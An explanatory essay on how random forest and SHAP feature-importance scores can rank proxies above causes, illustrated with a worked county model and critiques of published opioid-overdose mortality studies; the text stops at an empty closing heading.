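# Random forest feature importance in opioid-overdose data: can confounding diagnostics tell proxies from causes?

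## Predictors, causes, confounders and proxies

Drug overdose is the leading cause of death among Americans aged 18 to 44. The national overdose death rate rose from 6.1 per 100,000 people in 1999 to a peak of 32.6 in 2022, then fell to 23.1 in 2024 (Guo, Liu and Noor-E-Alam, *Modeling Drug Overdose Mortality Levels Using Social Vulnerability Indicators in U.S. Counties*, 2026). Rates differ widely from county to county, and many researchers now use machine learning to look for the reasons. They train a model to predict each county's death rate from input variables, called features, such as the unemployment rate. Then they compute a feature importance score for each feature, which measures how much the model's predictions rely on it. Researchers often discuss the highest-scoring features as risk factors, and sometimes as things to fix.

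Deas, Spannaus and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the importance of county-level characteristics in opioid-related mortality*, trained two models on thirteen county characteristics. In one model, the share of households without a vehicle ranked second in importance, and the researchers suggest that better access to vehicles may reduce deaths. Cars might save lives by letting people get to a clinic. But households without cars are often poor, and poverty may raise the risk of overdose in ways that a car wouldn't change. The share could rank second whether lacking a car itself raises the risk or is only a proxy for poverty.

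### How a forest makes its predictions

A decision tree is a model that sorts cases into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits. Training starts with all the counties in one group. The algorithm tries many cut-off values for each feature, such as unemployment above 7 percent, and keeps the split that most reduces the prediction error. Deas and colleagues measure that error as the average gap between predicted and actual death rates. The gain from a split is the error before it minus the size-weighted average error of the two new groups. The algorithm then splits each new group the same way, until the groups get too small or no split helps. The tree's prediction for a county is the average death rate of the training counties in its final group.

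A single tree tends to fit noise in its training data. A random forest therefore averages the predictions of hundreds of trees. Each tree is grown on a random resample of the counties and can use only a random subset of features at each split. XGBoost, the other tree method common in overdose research, grows its trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Both predict fairly well. In tests by Guo and colleagues, random forests accounted for 65 to 68 percent of the variation in the logarithm of death rates among counties held out of training, and XGBoost did slightly better.

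The algorithm splits on whichever available feature reduces the error most, whether or not that feature is a cause. If the actual cause of the deaths is missing from the data, the algorithm splits on its best proxy instead.

### Two meanings of "risk factor"

The term "risk factor" comes from the Framingham Heart Study, which used the phrase "factor of risk" in 1961 without defining it precisely. Huitfeldt (2016), in *Is caviar a risk factor for being a millionaire?*, lists four meanings the term has since acquired: a sign that helps with diagnosis, a sign that helps with forecasting, an action that changes the outcome, and a part of the mechanism that produces it. In his example, ordering caviar is decent evidence that a dinner companion is rich, but spending most of one's income on caviar can leave a person broke. The same variable can indicate higher risk under one meaning and lower risk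 under another. A past coronary bypass raises a doctor's estimate of a patient's heart risk, although the operation almost certainly lowered that risk.

Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*, distinguish two uses of risk factors, prediction and explanation. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, the "good" cholesterol, predicts heart disease, and drug companies developed an entire class of drugs around it. The drugs failed, and after more than 35 years of research, HDL cholesterol turned out to be a predictor and not a cause. Predictors that aren't causes can still be useful. A health department deciding where to send naloxone, the drug that reverses opioid overdoses, needs to know which counties are in danger, and a proxy may be enough to identify them.

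Problems arise when a study identifies predictors but makes recommendations as if they were causes. Reinhammar and Waernbaum (2025), in *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, reviewed 66 observational articles from the *Lancet*, *BMJ* and *JAMA* families of journals. The term "risk factor" appeared in the text of 59, sometimes meaning a cause and sometimes a predictor. (The search terms included the phrase, so the count is weak evidence of how common it is in medicine at large.) Journals often discourage causal language in observational work, but authors tend to imply causation anyway, for instance by stating an aim in terms of association and then recommending an intervention. Only three of the reviewed articles included a diagram of the assumed causal relationships.

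### Cause, confounder, proxy

For policy, a variable is a cause if intervening to change it would change the outcome. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate this with a patient named Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. If he would have lived without the transplant, the transplant caused his death. Similarly, a state program that hands out cars has an effect on a county if next year's death rate with the program, Y(1), differs from the rate without it, Y(0).

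Nobody ever observes both numbers, since the state either hands out the cars or does not. Researchers therefore compare different counties, some with many cars and some with few. That is a fair substitute only if the two sets of counties would have had the same death rates, on average, under the same policy. (Philosophers have also tried to turn the link between causing and manipulating into a complete definition of causation, a project that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses. Hernán and Robins stay largely agnostic about the metaphysics, and the practical definition works without it.)

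The usual reason for an unfair comparison is a confounder, a common cause of the feature and the outcome, which makes them vary together. A small diagram helps. Picture four points, with arrows that mean "affects":

- U is the amount of fentanyl, a very potent synthetic opioid, in the local drug supply.
- X is some county feature in the researcher's table.
- Z is a real cause of deaths, such as a shortage of addiction treatment.
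- Y is the overdose death rate.

Suppose a causal diagram has arrows from U to X, from U to Y and from Z to Y, but none from X to Y. U is a confounder of X and Y, and it is an unmeasured confounder if no column of the table records it. X is a proxy, meaning a feature that predicts the outcome because it is correlated with another variable that causes the outcome.

The equations X = U + noise and Y = 2U + Z + noise turn the diagram into an example county model with known causal effects. Counties with a high X tend to have a high U, and therefore more deaths, so X helps a forest trained without U predict deaths. But raising X by one unit in every county, while changing nothing else, would not change Y, because X does not appear in the equation for Y. Raising Z by one unit would raise Y by one, and raising U by one would raise Y by two.

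Defining a confounder as a common cause is a slight simplification. In *On the definition of a confounder* (2013), VanderWeele and Shpitser consider six candidate definitions and settle on a stricter one. They define a confounder as a variable that precedes the exposure and belongs to at least one minimal set of variables that removes confounding when an analyst adjusts for all of them. A set is minimal if dropping any member means it no longer removes confounding. They call a variable outside every such set a "surrogate confounder" if adjusting for it still reduces bias because it stands in for a real confounder. A proxy such as a rough record of the fentanyl supply can therefore be useful to adjust for, even though it is a poor target for intervention. VanderWeele and Shpitser also reject the popular rule that a variable is a confounder if adjusting for it changes the estimate.

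Proxies are fairly easy to find when the real cause is in the data. Kraemer (2009), in *Epidemiological Methods*, gives the example of ball-throwing ability at age ten, which might well predict teenage depression when analyzed alone. The prediction disappears once gender is included, because girls have higher rates of teenage depression and ball-throwing was only tracking gender. Kraemer's rule is that one of two correlated risk factors is a proxy for the other if only the other still matters when both are in the analysis. She adds that teaching girls to throw better is probably not worth the effort as a way to prevent depression. But if nobody had recorded gender, the rule could not have been applied and ball-throwing would still be treated as a risk factor. The same problem arises with a county feature that tracks an unrecorded drug supply.

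### Four ways to lead a ranking

A feature may have a causal effect on deaths, as access to methadone, a medication for opioid addiction, plausibly does. Guo and colleagues cite a modelling study that attributed 8 percent of the excess opioid deaths in 2020 to declines in treatment with methadone and injectable naltrexone. If that is right, a feature that recorded the number of treatment places should rank high, and restoring those places would save lives.

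A feature may instead measure a cause with error. Police seizures of drugs that contain fentanyl are a measure of the local supply, and Guo and colleagues propose using seizure records to adjust for it. The measure is noisy because it also depends on how many officers are looking and how many samples the laboratory tests. Halving the number of tests would halve the recorded seizures without preventing any deaths. A noisy measure still points to the cause, and where two exist, Kraemer advises combining them into a better one.

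Some features share a common cause with deaths but have no effect of their own. In the models of Guo and colleagues, a larger racial and ethnic minority share lowered the predicted death rate in every period from 2016 to 2021. They warn against reading this as protection and think the feature more plausibly marks differences in geographic exposure. On that reading, a county's location and history partly explain both who lives there and how much fentanyl has reached it. The arrows are the same as for drug seizures, with something else affecting both the feature and the deaths, and no arrow from the feature to the deaths. Unlike drug seizures, though, a count of residents isn't meant to measure the drug supply, so the feature's name doesn't show what it is tracking.

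Finally, a feature may be a consequence of drug use. The number of naloxone doses that ambulance crews give in a county would predict its overdose deaths very well, because both rise with the number of overdoses. As with the bypass operation, the effect is the opposite of what the prediction suggests, since giving fewer doses would cause more deaths. Using last year's features to predict this year's deaths, as Deas and colleagues do, only partly solves this problem. Addiction lasts for years, so last year's consequences of drug use still help predict this year's deaths.

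Real features often fit several of these descriptions at once. Unemployment may push people toward drugs, and heavy drug use also costs people their jobs. Lack of a vehicle can delay emergency care and can also be a sign of poverty. Deas and colleagues point out that low car ownership may reflect good public transport in New York City but extreme isolation in Appalachia. In the example county model, X is both a cause and a proxy if it has a small effect of its own, so that Y = 2U + Z + 0.5X + noise. Raising X by one unit then raises deaths by 0.5, but a comparison between counties shows a larger difference because counties with a high X also tend to have more fentanyl. The useful question is then how much of the association between X and deaths is causal.

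### Counties and people

Even a model that fully explained the differences between counties would not establish which people are at risk. Inferring something about individuals from group data is the ecological fallacy, and the minority share shows how misleading that can be. The county models predicted fewer deaths where more residents belonged to minorities. Yet *Vital Signs*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on 25 states and the District of Columbia, put the 2020 overdose death rate at 38.9 per 100,000 for Black people and 30.7 for White people. The two analyses cover different places, and "minority" includes groups other than Black people. But even if the places and groups matched exactly, both results could be true, because one compares counties and the other compares people.

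Suppose that county A has a lot of fentanyl and is 10 percent Black and 90 percent White, with death rates of 50 for Black residents and 40 for White residents. Its overall rate is 41. County B has little fentanyl and is half Black and half White, with rates of 20 and 15, so its overall rate is 17.5. Black residents die at a higher rate in both counties, but the county with the larger Black share has less than half the overall death rate. A model trained only on overall rates will correctly predict fewer deaths where the Black share is larger. Similarly, a high death rate in a county with few cars does not show that the people who died were the ones without cars.

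Some causes, such as a new bus line or treatment clinic, act on a whole county, and county death rates are a reasonable place to look for their effects. But county data alone cannot support conclusions about which residents are at risk, a limit Guo and colleagues acknowledge in their own results.

### Two questions

Whether the model relies on a feature and whether changing that feature would change the outcome are separate questions. The model and its data are enough to answer the first, at least in principle, because anyone can alter the feature's values and see how the predictions change. Answering the second requires an experiment or an assumption about the world outside the data, usually that no important confounder is missing. That assumption looks doubtful for overdose deaths, since Guo and colleagues list the reach and potency of local fentanyl among the confounders they could not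 measure.

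## What a random forest's importance scores measure

A model's reliance on a feature can mean either how strongly the feature moves the model's predictions or how much it adds to the model's accuracy. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) lists these as separate kinds of importance, along with a third, which is causal. Random forest software reports scores for the first two but not for the third.

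### Impurity importance

Computing impurity importance adds little work to training. Whenever the algorithm splits a group of counties, it records the gain, or reduction in error. The error is usually the variance of death rates within a group.

Impurity importance measures how much the splits on a feature reduce the variance in death rates within groups of counties. Suppose 100 of 1,000 counties are in a group whose death rates have a variance of 40. A split on unemployment sends 60 of them left, where the variance is 20, and 40 right, where it is 25. The split reduces the variance by 40 − 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 18. The group holds a tenth of all counties, so the split adds 1.8 to unemployment's score for that tree. Unemployment's impurity importance is the total from all its splits in a tree, averaged over the trees. The version for yes-or-no outcomes is called Gini importance. XGBoost's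 version, called gain, produced one of the two rankings that Deas and colleagues published.

The algorithm keeps a split only if it reduces the error on the training data. Every split therefore adds to a feature's score, even if the feature is pure noise, and features with many distinct values gain more by chance. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 120 cases each. The outcome was a coin flip unrelated to any of the five features. One feature was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. An unbiased score would have been about the same for all five, but Gini importance was much higher for the continuous feature and the ones with many categories. A feature with two categories can split the data in only one way, a feature with four in seven ways, and a feature with twenty in more than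 half a million, so features with more categories have more chances to reduce the training error by luck.

The researchers then made the two-category feature informative by setting the chance of a positive outcome at 30 percent in one category and 70 percent in the other. Its average Gini importance barely rose, and the score still did not identify it as informative. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) offers a corrected version that removes the bias and is almost as fast to compute. In county data, the uncorrected score would be biased against a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a county has a methadone clinic. This bias is probably a smaller problem for Deas and colleagues, whose thirteen features are all percentile ranks.

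### Permutation importance

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced along with random forests in 2001, tests the finished model. The software shuffles one feature's column, so that each county gets some other county's value, and checks how much worse the predictions become:

importance of feature j = average of (y − prediction with j shuffled)² − average of (y − original prediction)²

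For a forest, the usual version scores each tree only on the roughly 37 percent of counties that its random resample left out.

Noise features score close to zero on average, a clear improvement on impurity importance. But in simulations by Strobl and colleagues, the scores of noise features with many categories varied a lot between data sets. With the standard R software, the informative feature ranked first in 93 percent of data sets when its effect was strong. When its effect was weak (45 against 55 percent), it ranked first in only 19 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from picking one of the five features at random. An alternative forest algorithm that the researchers recommend raised those figures to 99 and 37 percent.

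### A proxy that outscores a cause

The example county model, with X = U + noise and Y = 2U + Z + noise, shows what permutation importance does when a cause is missing. The fentanyl supply U and the real cause Z are independent, and each has a variance of 1 across counties. The noise in X has a variance of 0.25, so X has a variance of 1.25. The noise in Y has a variance of 1. All variables are normally distributed and measured from their averages, so a negative value is below average.

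If the table has no column for U, the best guess of U is 0.8X, because the covariance of X and U divided by the variance of X is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The best prediction of deaths is therefore 2 × 0.8X + Z, or 1.6X + Z, with a mean squared error of 1.8.

Shuffling replaces X with X′, the value from a random county, and changes the prediction by 1.6 × (X′ − X). The difference between two unrelated values of X has a variance of 2.5, so the average squared change is 1.6² × 2.5 = 6.4. The model's original errors are uncorrelated with X, so the mean squared error rises by that amount, from 1.8 to 8.2. The same calculation for Z gives 1² × 2 = 2. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that, for linear models in general, a feature's permutation importance is twice its squared coefficient times its variance.

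The proxy, X, scores 6.4 even though it has no effect on deaths, while the real cause scores 2. The computation is correct, because a model without U does rely on X that heavily.

If we add a column for U, the best prediction becomes 2U + Z, with a coefficient of zero on X. The importance of X falls to 0 even though nothing about X or the counties has changed, while U scores 2 × 2² × 1 = 8 and Z stays at 2.

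These are the scores of a perfect model with unlimited data. A real forest averages death rates within groups, which flattens its predictions at the extremes and tends to lower the scores of strong features. Adding U also would not lower X's score all the way to 0, because the algorithm can still split on X when the random subset of features for a split includes X but not U. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated a similar case, in which a feature with no effect had a correlation of 0.9 with two strong causes, close to the 0.89 between X and U. When the algorithm had several features to choose from at each split, trees used the feature with no effect for their first split more often than they used causes that were as strong as those two but uncorrelated with any other feature.

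### Correlated features and impossible counties

Correlated features can also split importance between them. Suppose the table lacks U but has two proxies, each equal to U plus its own noise with a variance of 0.25. The best prediction puts a coefficient of about 0.89 on each, and each scores 2 × 0.89² × 1.25, or just under 2. A single proxy scored 6.4, well above Z, but with two proxies, each ranks slightly below Z. Shuffling the two together gives a joint importance of about 7.1. A feature's rank therefore depends partly on how many similar columns the data includes. Hooker and Mentch consider joint tests of this kind the most reliable check for this effect.

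Shuffling one of several correlated features also creates cases that could not exist. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a medical model includes both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling pregnancy makes it predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. In county data, shuffling might combine one county's 4 percent poverty rate with another's 20 percent unemployment. The importance score then depends on the model's predictions for combinations of values unlike any in its training data.

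Hooker and Mentch measured the effect by simulating an outcome with ten features and known coefficients. Five features had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear models ranked all of them correctly. A tree must put an impossible case into one of its existing groups, and the nearest group may contain training cases that resemble it in only one of the two features. So changing a feature that doesn't matter can still change the prediction a lot.

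SHAP values have the same problem, according to *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fitted a linear regression with interactions to Boston house prices from the 1970s. For one house with a predicted value of about $6,000, the property tax rate received a SHAP value equivalent to $448,000. The calculation included imaginary houses with predicted prices as low as minus $1 million. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, probably because a forest's predictions are averages of outcomes in its training data. Impossible cases may therefore distort a forest's importance ranking without producing values absurd enough for a researcher to notice.

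### Conditional permutation

One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among cases that are similar in other respects. The conditional permutation importance of Strobl and colleagues does this separately for each tree:

1. Measure the tree's accuracy on the cases left out of its resample.
2. Take the features correlated with the one of interest, and use the tree's own cut-off values for them to divide the cases into cells.
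3. Shuffle the feature of interest within each cell and measure the accuracy again.
4. Record the drop in accuracy, and average it over all trees.

For a linear model, a feature's conditional permutation score is twice its squared coefficient times the variance that remains in the feature once the other features are known. Hooker and Mentch show that dropping the feature and retraining the model gives half that score, so the ranking is the same. In simulations by Strobl and colleagues, conditional permutation reduced the scores of correlated features that had little or no effect, but did not completely remove their advantage.

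In the example county model, U has a variance of only 0.2 once X is known, so its conditional importance is 2 × 2² × 0.2 = 1.6.

| Feature | True effect on deaths | Permutation importance, U not recorded | Permutation importance, U recorded | Conditional importance, U recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (proxy) | 0 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Z (real cause) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| U (fentanyl supply) | 2 | – | 8 | 1.6 |

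The proxy, X, correctly gets no importance, but U, the strongest cause, now ranks below Z because X carries most of the information in U. Conditional importance measures what a feature adds to the other columns, which can be very little even for a strong cause. If the table has no column for U, conditional permutation leaves the scores unchanged because X and Z are independent, and X still scores 6.4.

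Strobl and colleagues use hospitals to illustrate the benefit of conditioning. Hospitals with more surgical complications also have more deaths, but the correlation disappears when we compare patients who were equally ill. As with Kraemer's ball-throwing example, conditioning works only if the real cause is in the data.

### SHAP values

SHAP values divide a single prediction among the features. They adapt the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The calculation starts from the model's average prediction and reveals a county's features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the change in the expected prediction when its value is revealed. That change can depend on which features came earlier, so the SHAP value is the average over all possible orders:

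SHAP value of feature i = average over orders of [v(earlier features and i) − v(earlier features)]

Here v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. A county's SHAP values add up to its prediction minus the average prediction. To rank features, researchers usually average each feature's absolute SHAP values over all counties.

If the data has no column for U, a county one unit above average in both X and Z has a predicted death rate 2.6 above average. X accounts for 1.6 of that and Z for 1, so the proxy again receives a larger share than the real cause.

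Interventional SHAP fills in the features that are not yet known with values drawn from all counties. Conditional SHAP, also called observational, draws them only from counties that match the known features. The two methods agree when features are independent, but not when they are correlated. Suppose the table does include U and the model is 2U + Z, and consider a county where both U and X are 1. Interventional SHAP gives U a value of 2 and X a value of 0, since the model doesn't use X. Under conditional SHAP, once X is known to be 1, the expected value of U is about 0.8, which raises the expected prediction by 1.6. X gets 1.6 if it comes before U and nothing if it comes after, for an average of 0.8. U gets the remaining 1.2.

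### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that conditional SHAP is a mistake. In their example, two yes-or-no features always have the same value and the model uses only the first, but conditional SHAP still gives half of the credit to the second. They prefer the interventional version because a model's inputs cause its output, and the right way to study a cause is to change it while holding everything else fixed.

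The "intervention" here is a change to the program's inputs. Janzing and colleagues state that they are not discussing causal relations among features in the real world. An interventional SHAP value of 1.6 for X means that entering an average value in the X column would lower the prediction by 1.6. The word "interventional" is easy to misread as a claim about what would happen in the county.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. That version, which is true to the model, is therefore the right one for someone who wants to know why a bank's model turned them down.

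In their other test, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of the genes plus noise, then trained a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. They call this being true to the data. Every cause in this test was one of the 1,000 recorded genes. If the cause isn't recorded, spreading credit among the recorded features can only move it from one proxy to another.

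Conditional SHAP also has the practical drawback of requiring an estimate of how all the features vary together. Sundararajan and Najmi, in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), found the method highly sensitive to sparse data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as a source of controversy.

### Causal Shapley values

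Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, try to include the causal relations that both versions leave out. Their v(S) is the expected prediction if someone actually set the features in S to their values and the other features responded as they would in the world. They tested the method on a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. A day in October and a day in December 2012 were both about 13°C and had similar predicted rentals. Interventional SHAP explained both predictions almost entirely by temperature. Causal Shapley values also gave credit to the season, which affects temperature, and so reflected that 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

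The method relies on causal knowledge from the analyst, who has to supply at least a partial ordering of the features from causes to effects. For features with the same place in the ordering, the analyst also has to judge whether they affect each other or share a common cause.

The method works well in the example county model when U is recorded and the diagram has an arrow from U to X. Setting X does not change U, so X gets 0. If the analyst draws the arrow backwards, from X to U, X gets 0.8 in the county where both equal 1. If U is missing, X gets 1.6 under any diagram of the remaining features, because the method explains the model's prediction, which depends directly on X.

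Banerjee, Paul and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19*, used causal Shapley values to study infection rates in US counties. In one causal ordering, they assumed that the non-white share of the population is a cause of unemployment, and in another they assumed the reverse. They call the choice "quite subjective." To check how much the ordering mattered, they shuffled the groups of features in one ordering 20 times, and the same three features stayed on top: non-white share, population density and average commute. They take this as a sign of robustness. But they only changed the assumed causal order of recorded features, so a proxy for something unrecorded could also have stayed on top.

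### When a partial dependence plot has a causal reading

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To draw it, an analyst sets the feature to the same value in every county, leaves all other features as they are, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. Zhao and Hastie noticed that the formula is identical to back-door adjustment, a standard formula in causal inference for estimating the effect of an intervention. The plot can therefore show a causal effect, provided that the analyst has a model that predicts well and a causal diagram that satisfies two conditions:

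- None of the other features in the model is an effect of the feature in the plot.
- The other features block every back-door path, meaning every path in the diagram that starts with an arrow into the feature and creates a non-causal association with the outcome.

If unemployment increases poverty and the model includes both, the plot for unemployment breaks the first condition because it holds poverty fixed and leaves out any deaths that unemployment causes by making people poor. In the example county model without U, the plot for X breaks the second condition because nothing blocks the path from X back to U and on to Y. The plot rises by 1.6 per unit, although the true effect is zero. The plot for Z correctly rises by 1 per unit. Adding U to the model makes the plot for X flat.

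Zhao and Hastie apply the method to the Boston data to study how air pollution affects house prices. Prices seem not to respond until nitrogen oxides reach about 0.67 on the data set's scale, then drop. To interpret this pattern causally, they assume that pollution affects none of the other features and that those features block every back-door path. They say these assumptions rest on their own judgment, and they leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding.

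### Why the scores cannot reveal a missing feature

In a second hypothetical set of counties, fentanyl plays no role. X and Z vary as before, and deaths are Y = 1.6X + Z + noise, where the noise has a variance of 1.8. X is now a real cause of deaths, and raising it by one unit raises deaths by 1.6, whereas raising it in the original counties has no effect on deaths.

A researcher who sees only X, Z and Y cannot tell the two sets apart, even with more counties or a better model. In both sets, X and Z are independent, with variances of 1.25 and 1, and the death rates of counties with a given X and Z are normally distributed around 1.6X + Z with a variance of 1.8. Any importance score computed from those three columns must therefore be the same, apart from sampling noise, whether X is a cause or a pure proxy.

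Newer methods also have this limit. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) shows which recorded variables contribute most to confounding, but warns users not to treat its values as proof that they have adjusted for enough variables. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) address missing features in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*. In their credit data, a feature that looked clearly important on its own lost its significance as they added others. They therefore report the range of importance scores across all models whose error is below a threshold. The analyst has to set that threshold high enough to include the models that would result from fixing the missing variable at each of its possible values.

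In the example county model, fixing U at its average leaves Z as the only predictor, with an error of 5, so the limit must be at least 5. The range for X then extends down to zero, which is the correct answer. An analyst who thought little was missing might set the limit at 2, just above the best model's error of 1.8, and would then keep only models in which X scores at least 4.8. In the second set of counties, where X is a real cause, a limit of 2 would be reasonable. Choosing between 2 and 5 requires knowledge about the drug supply that is not in the table.

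## Which features lead in models of opioid deaths

Researchers have ranked features in models of hospital patients, neighborhoods and counties, and the features that rank highest differ from study to study. Some of this variation reflects real differences between places and populations. The rest comes from the choice of features, how the team handled missing death counts, or the importance score itself.

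### A 28 percent share for the community

In *Relative importance of socioecological domains to predicting opioid-involved mortality*, Black, Czizik and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest on data from 429,005 patients with opioid-related hospital visits in 2016 (2014, according to the abstract). The patients came from 103 hospitals and were not a nationally representative sample. Death records for 2016 and 2017 showed who had died and which drugs had contributed. The team sorted the features into four groups and added up the Gini importance within each.

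| Group of features | Share of importance | Leading features |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, not about drugs | 45.1% | Age (7.3%), primary and secondary source of payment (2.2% each) |
| Community | 27.9% | Violent crime (1.1%), income inequality (1.0%), poor English (0.93%) |
| Individual, about drugs | 22.5% | Opioid-related disorder (6.2%), heroin poisoning (2.4%), nicotine-related disorder (1.6%) |
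| Hospital | About 4.5% | Census division (1.8%), rurality (0.83%), patient origin (0.81%) |

Black and colleagues conclude that interventions on broad social conditions may do a lot to reduce drug deaths. Their argument depends on the community features' combined score of 27.9 percent, since no single community feature scored much above 1 percent. But a combined score grows with the number of features, and this group must contain at least 30, because its third-ranked feature scored 0.93 percent. A diagnosis of opioid-related disorder scored 6.2 percent by itself.

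Gini importance also favors the community features because it is biased toward features with many distinct values, and a community average has far more possible values than a yes-or-no diagnosis code. The community features accounted for 16.5 percent of total importance in a companion model of deaths that did not involve drugs, so part of their share in the opioid model probably has little to do with opioids.

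Patients from the same three-digit ZIP code all have the same value for every community feature. A tree can therefore use almost any community feature to pick out an area where many patients died, whatever the reason. Violent crime could score well because it leads to drug deaths or because high-crime areas in the sample had stronger drugs. Census division, which records only the part of the country a hospital is in, outscored every community feature.

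The forest's reported accuracy for opioid deaths is 99.3 percent. The study's table of patients lists 2,129 linked deaths, about 0.5 percent of the sample. If those are the opioid-involved deaths, as the breakdown by drug suggests, predicting survival for every patient would be 99.5 percent accurate. Accuracy is a poor measure for such a rare outcome. A forest could be less accurate than that constant prediction and still rank patients by risk quite well, but the 99.3 percent figure is not evidence that this forest ranks them well.

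Another model covered only patients who died, and predicted which had moved from a weaker opioid at the hospital to a stronger one at death. Its top feature, at 15.5 percent, was having fentanyl at the hospital visit. Fentanyl is the strongest drug on the team's scale, so those patients could not move to a stronger one. The feature probably leads because of how the researchers defined the outcome.

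Black and colleagues acknowledge that correlated features can gain importance in a forest and that community income may stand in for a patient's own income. They also expect fentanyl, which spread widely after their data end, to make drug-related features more important.

### County rankings and missing death rates

A geographically weighted random forest fits a local forest around each county, using mainly nearby counties, so a feature's importance can differ from place to place. *Spatial analysis of county-level determinants of overdose mortality in the United States* (Ebrahimi, Alesheikh and Lotfata, 2025) reports an R² of 0.83 for its version, which means the model accounted for 83 percent of the variation in overdose mortality. The most important features on average were the Asian share of the population (with an importance of 12.8 percent), the African American share (10.1 percent)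 and the share of housing units with burdensome costs (9.9 percent).

An importance score doesn't show the direction of an association, but *Estimating County-Level Overdose Rates Using Opioid-Related Twitter Data* reports fewer overdose deaths in counties where a larger share of the population is Asian. Like the minority share in the models of Guo and colleagues, this feature probably tracks a county's location, urbanization and income rather than protecting anyone. The high R² is compatible with that reading because neighboring counties have similar death rates, so a local model can predict well by interpolating between them. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude only that local models could help agencies allocate resources.

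Deas and colleagues suggest that reducing unemployment and improving access to vehicles may measurably reduce opioid deaths. Their two models are XGBoost and an autoencoder, not random forests. The autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then expands it, in this case into predicted death rates.

Unemployment ranked first in XGBoost in every year, with an average score of 0.159. Minority share came second with 0.081. XGBoost's scores normally add up to 1. If these do, the other eleven features average 0.069, so unemployment stands out, but minority share's second place means very little. In the autoencoder, household crowding ranked first, and lack of a vehicle and multi-unit housing were within 5 percent of its score. Unemployment ranked seventh.

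Deas and colleagues settled on unemployment and vehicles partly because of a simpler comparison, which is weak evidence for targeting vehicles rather than poverty. They ranked the thirteen features by their average percentile in counties with extremely high death rates. Lack of a vehicle came first at 75.4, just ahead of poverty at 75.2. Lack of a vehicle, unlike poverty, was also among the five lowest features in counties with extremely low death rates.

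The death rates have a bigger problem, because many of them are estimates. To protect privacy, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) hides the count for any county with fewer than ten deaths, which removes about half of all counties each year. Deas and colleagues filled each gap with the average rate of the bordering counties. They tested this method by randomly deleting half the rates in a complete data set, and the filled-in values were off by about 25 percent on average. But the CDC hides the counties with the fewest deaths, not a random half. These counties are mostly small, and their rates can jump. In Menominee County, Wisconsin, the filled-in rate for 2021 was 26 per 100,000, and the reported rate for 2022 was 238.

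Filling in rates this way also weakens the test of the XGBoost model. The researchers split the counties into five random groups and predicted each group with a model trained on the other four. When a county with a filled-in rate is in the test group and its neighbors are in the training groups, its "true" rate is an average of rates used in training, and the neighbors probably resemble it in features like poverty and unemployment. The model can then score well without having learned anything that would hold in a new part of the country. Averaging also smooths out local differences in deaths, which may distort the ranking by raising the importance of features that vary by region.

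Deas and colleagues report accuracy above 91 percent in every year, but they calculate it by dividing each county's error by the largest error in the country that year. The figure is therefore not the share of deaths or counties that the models predicted correctly, and one very large error can raise it. XGBoost's highest score was 94.75 percent, in 2022. Its average error that year was 12.4 deaths per 100,000, when the average county rate was 27.3. The score was still high because the largest error, for Menominee County, was 237 deaths per 100,000.

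Tiruwa, Ghimire and Shah (2026), in *Social Determinants of Health and Fentanyl Overdose Mortality Across US Counties*, dropped the hidden counties instead of filling them in, which left 975 counties with data for 2022. With 25 features, XGBoost reached an R² of 0.457, compared with 0.421 for a random forest and 0.376 for linear regression. The four features with the highest SHAP values were disability, hypertension, smoking and lack of a vehicle. Unemployment was included in the models but was not one of the leading features.

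Dropping the hidden counties causes a different bias. They have about 31,000 residents on average, and ten deaths in a county that size is a rate of 32 per 100,000, compared with the study's national reference rate of 24. A county that small therefore enters the data only if its death rate is well above the national rate, so any feature typical of small counties will look like a risk factor.

This matters most for what Tiruwa and colleagues call treatment deserts, counties without a psychiatrist. Deaths relative to the national rate were 52.6 percent higher there than in other counties, and the researchers suggest that missing treatment may raise mortality beyond other social factors. But they compared simple averages, and only 127 of the 1,014 treatment deserts in the records had enough deaths to be included. The researchers worry that leaving out the rest led them to underestimate the role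 of social conditions, but for this comparison an overestimate seems more likely. The same selection may also make disability and smoking look more important, since the counties with more of both were also more rural. Tiruwa and colleagues state that one year of data cannot establish causes, though they also recommend expanding treatment in those 127 counties first.

### Neighborhoods and patients

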